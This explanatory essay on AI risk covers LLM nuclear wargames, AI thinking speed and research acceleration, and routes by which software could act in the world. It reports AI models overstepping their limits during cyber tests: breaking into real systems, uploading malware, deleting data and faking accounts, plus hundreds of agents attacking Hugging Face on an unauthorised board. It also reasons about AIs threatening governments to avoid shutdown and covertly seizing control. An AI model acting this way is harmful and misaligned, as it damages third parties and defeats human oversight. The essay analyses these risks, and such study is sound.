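A test without those rewards produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a country should do in a range of nuclear scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, one of the five options was to use nuclear weapons, and every model recommended it less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

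Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged 31 decisions, about 16 for each of the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 1 − 0.98³¹, or 47%, of games. The actual figure was 95%, so the rewards, the deadlines and the opponent's escalation probably matter too.

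These experiments are good evidence that a model's advice can depend on things that should not affect it. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. Such inconsistency would be a serious defect in an adviser to a president with ten minutes to decide.

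Like other wargames, these experiments cannot show how often real crises would end in nuclear war. A real president hears from several advisers, can telephone the other side, and expects to live with the consequences. Rivera and colleagues note that people playing comparable wargames tend to be more cautious than the models. The games also reveal little about an AI that seizes weapons for its own ends, because the researchers told the models to act for a country. They are relevant to the danger of taking bad advice from an AI and, to some extent, of delegating authority to one.

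### Would nuclear war kill everyone?

Hunger would probably cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall and crops would fail, including in countries that no bomb had hit. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate simulations with crop and fishery models for six possible wars, which produced between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion.

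The study used a world population of 6.7 billion, so the larger war would leave roughly a billion survivors. In the simulation, Australia could still feed itself, mainly on wheat. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend heavily on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a limited war between India and Pakistan would send up far less soot than earlier studies had assumed. But the famine estimates also leave out several things that could make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

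For RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers assumed that AI was trying to kill everyone and looked for a way it could succeed using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. The report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to kill them all, that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and that the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs.

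A rough calculation supports this. A 100-kiloton warhead would destroy most houses within about three kilometres, an area of about 30 square kilometres. If all 12,000 warheads were that size and none of their blasts overlapped, they would devastate 360,000 square kilometres, or about 0.25% of the world's land. The blasts could kill an enormous number of people, because populations are concentrated in cities, but they would miss most villages. Climate modellers have used a figure of 15 billion tonnes of soot for the asteroid impact, a hundred times the amount in the famine study's worst case.

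RAND found engineered diseases and deliberate global heating harder to rule out. Even with these methods, an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get human help or hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed, because it would probably have to hunt down the survivors. The report doesn't claim this is impossible. The Sociable, summarising it, adds that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and authority.

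### Why a capable system might avoid nuclear war

The last of RAND's conditions is the main reason to expect a capable AI to avoid nuclear war. As long as computers depend on human industry, a large nuclear war could cut off their supplies by destroying many of the cities where workers live. High-altitude explosions could also disable power grids across a continent. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a few warheads there could keep an AI from replacing its hardware for years.

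An AI would not need to be superintelligent to know that it depends on electricity. When Hagens asked whether AIs realise this, Soares replied that anyone can ask ChatGPT what it needs to keep running. He also said that a collapse of the world's supply chains would probably delay dangerous AI and give people more time. A nuclear war might have the same effect, but it would also do terrible harm.

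An AI with its own infrastructure would have even more to lose, because its factories and data centres would be large, fixed targets that governments could still attack with nuclear weapons. This is why Soares suggested that the machines might have to stop people from being able to use those weapons. They could do so without firing any, for example by sabotaging the systems that transmit launch orders or by persuading governments to disarm. An engineered disease would also suit such an AI better than a nuclear war, since it would leave the machines intact.

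Disarming every nuclear power would itself be dangerous. Submarines can stay hidden for months, and British ones carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. An AI that cut off their communications to prevent a nuclear war could start one, because the crews might conclude that such an attack had happened.

### Threats, bad planning and wars that people survive

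An AI might also want nuclear weapons so that it could, without firing them, threaten governments into handing over factories or leaving its computers switched on. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system is behind it, because no human leader can decide not to carry it out. But in Payne's own games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. Real governments might yield more often, since the games' rules punished backing down, or they might bomb the data centres.

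Whether a threat makes sense for an AI depends on its alternatives. Suppose a threat has a 25% chance of success, patiently gaining influence has a 60% chance, and failure is equally bad either way. A competent AI would then wait. But if its developers planned to replace it next week, waiting might have almost no chance of success, and the threat would be the better option. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under deadlines fits this reasoning, although it was playing a national leader and not trying to save itself. The argument that AI would avoid nuclear war is therefore weakest for a system that is about to be shut down.

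It also assumes that the AI plans well. A system can know that it needs electricity and still fail to see that its actions will cut off the supply. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it predicted only another threat and lost to a nuclear attack that turn. A superintelligence would by definition plan better, but less capable systems will exist first, and some may have access to weapons or the people who control them.

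The most basic objection is that extinction is a very high bar. A war that killed five billion people would be by far the worst disaster in history, even if it was not an existential catastrophe. It might also turn out to be one, since nobody knows whether the survivors could rebuild an industrial society with the most accessible coal and oil already gone. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would see much less difference between five billion deaths and eight billion than Soares does. They might reasonably give priority to the risk that a false alarm starts a war, which has nearly happened already and doesn't require superintelligence.

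## How much faster than people could AI think, and what would that change?

Soares asked Hagens to imagine AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people. This speed-up factor is how many times faster a system does a piece of mental work than a skilled person. An AI with a factor of 10,000 would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. Even a factor of 100 would be extraordinary, since the same year of thinking would take about 3.7 days.

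| Speed-up factor | Time needed for a year of thought | Thought that fits into one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | 10 days |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years |

These figures count every hour of the year. A person with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year, and a system with a speed-up factor of 10,000 would get through that in 12 minutes. But faster thinking would not speed up everything else. If the system ran a laboratory test that takes an hour, it could do nearly 14 months of thinking before the result came in.

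### Speed, copies and quality

An AI could outdo people by thinking faster, working in many copies at once, or thinking better. People often discuss these advantages without separating them. Yudkowsky's billion von Neumanns, for example, have all three.

One of MIRI's examples shows how to separate the effect of speed from the effect of running many copies. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human player three days later. DeepMind, the company that built it, reported that it played 4.9 million games against itself in that time and took about 0.4 seconds over each move. A game of 200 moves would last 80 seconds, 180 times faster than a four-hour game between professionals. At that speed, playing one game at a time, it would have finished only about 3,200 games in three days. To reach 4.9 million, it must have played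 about 1,500 at once, so copies contributed more than speed did.

Copies help when a job splits into independent parts. Ten thousand copies can check ten thousand chemical compounds in the time one copy takes to check one, but they can't finish a proof ten thousand times sooner if each step depends on the one before. The number of copies can grow very quickly, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the number of AIs the world could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, with more hardware accounting for a factor of 2.5 and more efficient running for a factor of 10. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

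The quality of thought is harder to measure than its speed. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after the equivalent of a thousand years. Presumably it would not. Small differences between people seem to matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although their brains are about the same size. MIRI adds that human brains could not easily grow larger because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

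Running a model faster or in more copies does not make up for poor quality. Ten thousand copies of a model that falls short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee are likely to share its blind spots, just as a fleet of robotaxis shares its software.

### Transistors and neurons

MIRI expects AI to think much faster than people, partly because of its hardware. Transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A neuron rarely fires more than about 200 times a second, while the chips in data centres run at around 2 billion cycles a second.

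A thought takes many steps, and the number differs between a brain and an AI, so an AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. People recognise a face in less than half a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred neurons to fire one after another. The brain manages this because billions of neurons work at the same time. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token requires a calculation that runs through its whole network.

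Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, writes about 103 tokens a second, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through about 19 million cycles while the model writes one token. The chip's transistors are ten million times faster than neurons, but the model writes only about 30 times faster than a person talks.

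Most of those cycles go to moving numbers around. For every token, the chips must fetch the network's numbers from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. A large model also runs on several chips, which have to exchange results. Once a chip has fetched the numbers, it can use them for many users' conversations at once, so with today's hardware it is easier to serve more people, in effect running more copies of the model, than to speed up any one answer.

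The comparison with neurons is still evidence that thinking can go much faster than it does in the brain. No known law of physics limits thinking to human speed, and better memory or specialised chips would make AI faster. MIRI also points out that existing systems already write prose and code far faster than people, and it sees no reason for that advantage to disappear when they can do everything else the smartest people can do. But some of the advantage has already disappeared as models have improved, because the best ones spend longer on each problem.

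### How fast the models of 2026 work

A hundred and three tokens a second is about 4,600 words a minute, compared with about 150 for a person talking. The fastest model on an earlier list, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, was Mercury 2, which wrote 939 tokens a second, or about 42,000 words a minute. The next fastest wrote 436 tokens a second, and neither was among the most capable models on the list.

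Writing speed exaggerates how fast the best models think, because they write long notes to themselves before they answer. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 took 232 seconds to begin an answer, enough time to write about 18,000 words of notes at 103 tokens a second. It also took 44.1 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, which includes programming, science and office work, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. It scored higher than any other model and was the second slowest of the 73 in its comparison group.

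Working out a speed-up factor also requires knowing how long people take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a software task by the time a human expert needs for it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 66 hours. METR calls this measure a time horizon, and it describes how hard a task the model can handle, not how long the model takes.

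If a model finished one of those 12-hour tasks in 44 minutes, its speed-up factor would be about 16. If half its attempts failed and somebody had to rerun them, the factor would fall to about 8, before counting the time needed to check the work. This is only an illustration, because the 12 hours and the 44 minutes come from different models and different tests, but it suggests how far a present-day system could be from 10,000 on long, difficult work. On short, easy work, such as summarising a book, the factor can already be in the hundreds.

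Customers can also pay Anthropic for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). An hour of fast mode therefore costs up to five times as much as an hour at normal speed. For the same money, a customer could run five normal copies, which together would write twice as much as one fast copy. Fast mode makes sense only if the work cannot be divided or the answer is urgent.

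### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates what an enormous speed-up could do by putting humanity in the position of the AI. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to change in brightness, one every second, and the pattern of bright and dim is a message. It stops after about six weeks and some four million bits. Scientists spend the next ten years trying to understand it, and one group suggests that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives and fits that theory. More follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what it will show.

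Thousands of years later, the pictures show tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that the aliens are slow and not very bright, and that the human universe is a simulation running on an alien computer. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, break into alien servers and read a handful of physics papers. They spend about a century working out the alien equivalent of how proteins fold, then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that came in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines, which build better machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

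Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion, or six million times the 10,000 that Soares used. At his figure, the same three days would give humanity only 82 years. The people in the story also have numbers and quality on their side, since they are an entire civilisation in which Einsteins are common. They stay united and keep their secret for longer than animals have lived on land. When they act, their designs work in the aliens' world, although they have tested them only in simulation.

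Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein learned far less from observation than was theoretically possible. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not be the leading hypothesis. That qualification matters because thinking of a theory is different from knowing that it is true. For a falling apple, general relativity and Newton's older theory differ by less than one part in a hundred million, too little for any webcam to detect.

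The history of general relativity supports both sides. Einstein's theory immediately explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than 50 years, so a better thinker could have used that evidence much earlier. But the test that made the theory famous, a measurement of starlight bending around the Sun, had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919, and faster thinking would not have made the eclipse happen sooner. The people in the story also have to wait. Most of humanity stays frozen, with a small crew on watch, while the aliens finish their gestures.

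### The part of a project that isn't thinking

The limit on what fast thinking can achieve follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose thinking makes up a share f of the time a project takes, and AI does that part k times faster. It now takes f/k of the original time. If the remaining 1 − f takes as long as before, the whole project runs

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to argue that adding processors would help less than people hoped.

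| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, thinking 10,000 times faster makes the project about 10 times faster, and thinking 100 times faster makes it about 9 times faster. So for most projects, it hardly matters whether Soares's number is right or a hundred times too high. Thinking 10,000 times faster would make a project 1,000 times faster only if thinking took up about 99.9% of its time.

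Some work comes close to 100%. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because Go can be played entirely inside a computer. Writing software and finding weaknesses in it are similar, at least until somebody has to try the program on real users or machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields like these and least where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That would transform the world, but the speedup is a little over 10 times, far less than 10,000.

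### Can better thinking avoid the wait?

A natural objection is that the formula treats the rest of the project as fixed, when a better thinker would shorten it. A brilliant scientist can learn from one well-chosen experiment what a mediocre scientist learns from twenty. A system with many copies could also run experiments in parallel or replace some with simulations. If these methods make the rest of the project m times shorter, the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − f)/m + f/k). With f at 90%, k at 10,000 and m at 5, the project runs about 50 times faster instead of 10. The objection is right in principle, but the size of the gain depends on how large m can be.

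Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good test of how much time faster thinking could save. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company settled on its vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved two days of the eleven months between the sequence's publication and authorisation, although researchers had already done much of the thinking while studying related viruses.

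A vaccine normally takes years to develop. Companies and governments saved most of that time on Covid-19 vaccines by overlapping the stages of testing and building production lines before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This supports the claim that more can happen at once, but some waits can't be shortened this way. Moderna gave its main trial's 30,000 volunteers two doses 28 days apart, then had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. More volunteers would have shortened the wait for infections, but not the gap between doses or the two months that regulators wanted to watch for side effects.

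Better thinking might save more with other drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. A system that could pick out the successful one beforehand would save a great deal of money, and would save years where companies test candidates one after another. But the successful drug would still have to go through its trial. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs often last 18 months because the disease progresses slowly. A change in the blood that reliably predicted later decline would shorten these trials, but researchers would first have to follow patients long enough to establish that it was reliable.

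A misaligned AI might not care about patients or regulators, and could skip the trials and act on an untested prediction. That might be good enough for some purposes, especially if a failure would do it little harm and it could try again. If a failure would reveal its intentions, it would have more reason to test first, and the tests would take time.

Chip manufacture has a similar limit. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, going through hundreds of steps. Engineers can put many experimental designs on a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, so the main obstacle is the number of rounds in which each design depends on the results of the last. If better thinking and better simulations cut five rounds to two, the work would take six months instead of 15, which is 2.5 times faster. To go further, a system would have to speed up the factory itself,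 which depends more on machines than on thought.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments need computers rather than patients, but computing time is scarce. The best public evidence of how much AI has sped up this research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

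METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, a year of Anthropic's recent progress would have taken about two years.

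Other reasonable methods of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

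METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without any human help.

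Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores.

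Doubling the pace of progress probably requires speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If better methods used to supply half to two thirds of the improvement, and computing power is still growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

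Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing time for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with progress proportional to the square root of each. Doubling or tripling progress with the same computing time would then require researchers' work to go roughly 4 to 9 times faster. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the required speed-up to perhaps 10 times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models already speed up their own work about 12 times.

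Faster work does not always mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, while its models are improving about twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has applied Amdahl's law to coding, although some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, faster coding can at most double their output. An eightfold increase would mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code needs less of it and may be worth less.

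Amdahl's law and Cotra's model also give very different forecasts. If researchers work 10 times faster but AI research as a whole goes only twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that the researchers' work took up about 56% of the total time before the speed-up. Even infinitely fast researchers could then make AI research at most 2.25 times faster. Cotra's model has no such ceiling, because researchers with more time to think can get more out of the same computing time. Every fourfold increase in their speed doubles the rate at which they find better methods. Cotra says that if the acceleration feeds on itself in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

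Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. That finding favours Cotra's model over a strict ceiling, but the analysis behind it is among the material Anthropic redacted.

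## How could software affect the physical world at all?

The usual answer is that a great deal of human work already consists of sending messages. A manager working from home can hire staff, order steel and close a factory. This is a reply to the objection that an AI, however fast it thinks, is a program with no hands that people could seemingly ignore or unplug. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines powerful AI partly by its ability to do anything a person can do remotely, including giving people directions, ordering materials and directing experiments.

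The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people for help, according to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*. Each of the main routes has at least one real example from 2025 or 2026, though most of these examples needed a lot of human help.

### Hiring and persuading people

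In June 2025 the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from several companies work together, asked four models to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The models planned an interactive storytelling evening and sent invitations, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco. A human volunteer hosted the event.

That spring, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, filled the shelves and stood in for the wholesalers. The shop lost money. Claude once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

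The supplement gives more weight to what happened in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users. So many users demanded it back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o had not been trying to recruit anyone, so a smarter AI that did try might achieve much more. But asking a company to bring back a product takes little effort, so the demands are weak evidence that people would knowingly help an AI to harm them. Helpers who didn't know the purpose of their work would be easier to find, since someone paid to sign a lease or collect a parcel may never ask what the project is for.

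### Machines and laboratories

AI can also direct machines that people have already built. In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover drove 456 metres across Mars in two trips, along routes Claude had planned. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested the commands on a simulated rover, changed them slightly and sent them to Perseverance. The engineers could have rejected any part of the plan.

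Automated laboratories let software do experiments. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to one run by Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, and reported in February 2026 that the model had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and used the results of each round to plan the next. Robots did most of the laboratory work, but people prepared and loaded the chemicals and supervised the equipment.

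In both projects, experts wanted the AI to succeed and could see what it was doing. A misaligned AI would have to hide its purpose from people like them. Laboratories and manufacturers can check who their customers are and refuse suspicious orders, but a firm that makes one ordinary component may not know what the finished product is.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect robots to become easier for an AI to use. They think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and that AI companies may well put AI in charge of whole fleets without being tricked into it. They also suggest that a superintelligence might need no robots at all, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. No documented case comes close to that, and it would require designs that work with very little testing.

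### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

AI has needed the least help when working through computer networks. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much longer assessment.

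In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration allowed it to reach the real internet. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, as is standard in such tests. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, without human guidance.

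| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | As part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
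| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | As part of a replica of the whole internet, until the model realised that it was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic first attributed the models' attacks on real targets to a belief that the targets were simulated, but by September it had revised that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the attack, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same computer output without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that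 its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about the harm they might do.

The company considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the exercise. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The break-ins are good evidence that software can enter real systems and do damage there without human guidance. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would seek power for itself, although during its attack Mythos 5 did look for money to pay for a phone number it needed.

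When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They always stated first that they were in a simulation, which was true in this case, so their rate on the real internet may be different.

Mythos 5 also tried to work through a person, in a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the most severe case AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

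AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An OpenAI model has shown similar behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

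### Amodei's warning about the internet

In a much larger incident in July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get past a hacking test.

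In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this incident as one of two reasons why AI companies should slow down. He writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, but he thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that, 6–12 months later, such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller.

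Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, summarises Amodei's warning as AI potentially taking over the entire internet in 6–12 months. Amodei wrote about what a swarm might be able to do by some time between March and September 2027, given how fast AI is improving, and was not forecasting that a takeover will happen.

He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. Five hundred billion dollars is less than half a per cent of the world's annual output, so the initial disaster would be far from existential. Most hijacked devices would also be too weak to run a leading model. A swarm could use them to attack other computers or make money, but it would still need data centres to run the model.

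### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that means like these could be enough for AIs to defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and has since joined Anthropic. His argument assumes AIs only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Other writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that invents overwhelming weapons and manipulates people with superhuman skill. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it.

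Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI arriving around 2036. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training would run

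10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

At first, people could attack or disconnect the few places that held most of the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well while they look for a headquarters where they could run servers and factories without risking a shutdown. Human allies could own it on paper. Or AIs inside a company might appear to be doing their jobs while using its servers for their own purposes. From a secure base, they could build military equipment, take control of other people's, or develop weapons such as engineered diseases. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which rebels avoid hopeless attacks and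 wait until enough of them can act together.

He does not think keeping the number of AIs small would remove the danger. A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit some people and grow from there. The operation might look to outsiders like an ordinary financial firm renting computers.

If Karnofsky is right, the danger does not depend on unknown technology. People have already used fraud, hacking, bribery and war to overthrow governments. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be much cleverer than people could therefore still have a reason to fear it. But the argument also makes the danger look more like older ones, since the AIs might win in much the same way as a human army.

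### Could people switch it off?

The strongest practical obstacle is that people control the electricity and the chips. An H100, a chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. His 320 million copies would need 32 million of these chips. Nobody could hide that many, because they would draw about 22 gigawatts, the output of some twenty large nuclear reactors. The chips in a secret headquarters with 10,000 of them would draw only about 7 megawatts, which a large factory might use, but they could run just 100,000 copies.

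To come close to outnumbering people, the AIs would therefore have to run mostly in data centres that people had built and could see. Karnofsky expects companies to provide these data centres because running AIs will be profitable. If the economy had come to depend on those AIs, switching them all off would seriously damage it, so governments might hesitate.

They would also have to notice the problem. AISI's security team discovered the July incident after it saw data leaving a test system. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until August, after an earlier search had missed it.

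The assumption that AIs would cooperate is harder to defend. AIs with different goals would have reasons to distrust one another, and one might gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it. If each of 10,000 AIs had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of informing on the others, the chance that none of them would inform would be about one in 22,000. Copies of the same model are not independent, though, and might all make the same choice.

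OpenAI's incident is evidence that hundreds of agents can work together without permission. But the agents had the same developer and were trying to pass the same kind of test, which is very different from rival companies' models joining forces against humanity.

Franzen argues that people would have many ways to fight back, including comparably powerful AIs on their side. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI, but it fails if the defenders' AIs are working with the attackers. They disagree mostly about whether people could trust their own AIs.

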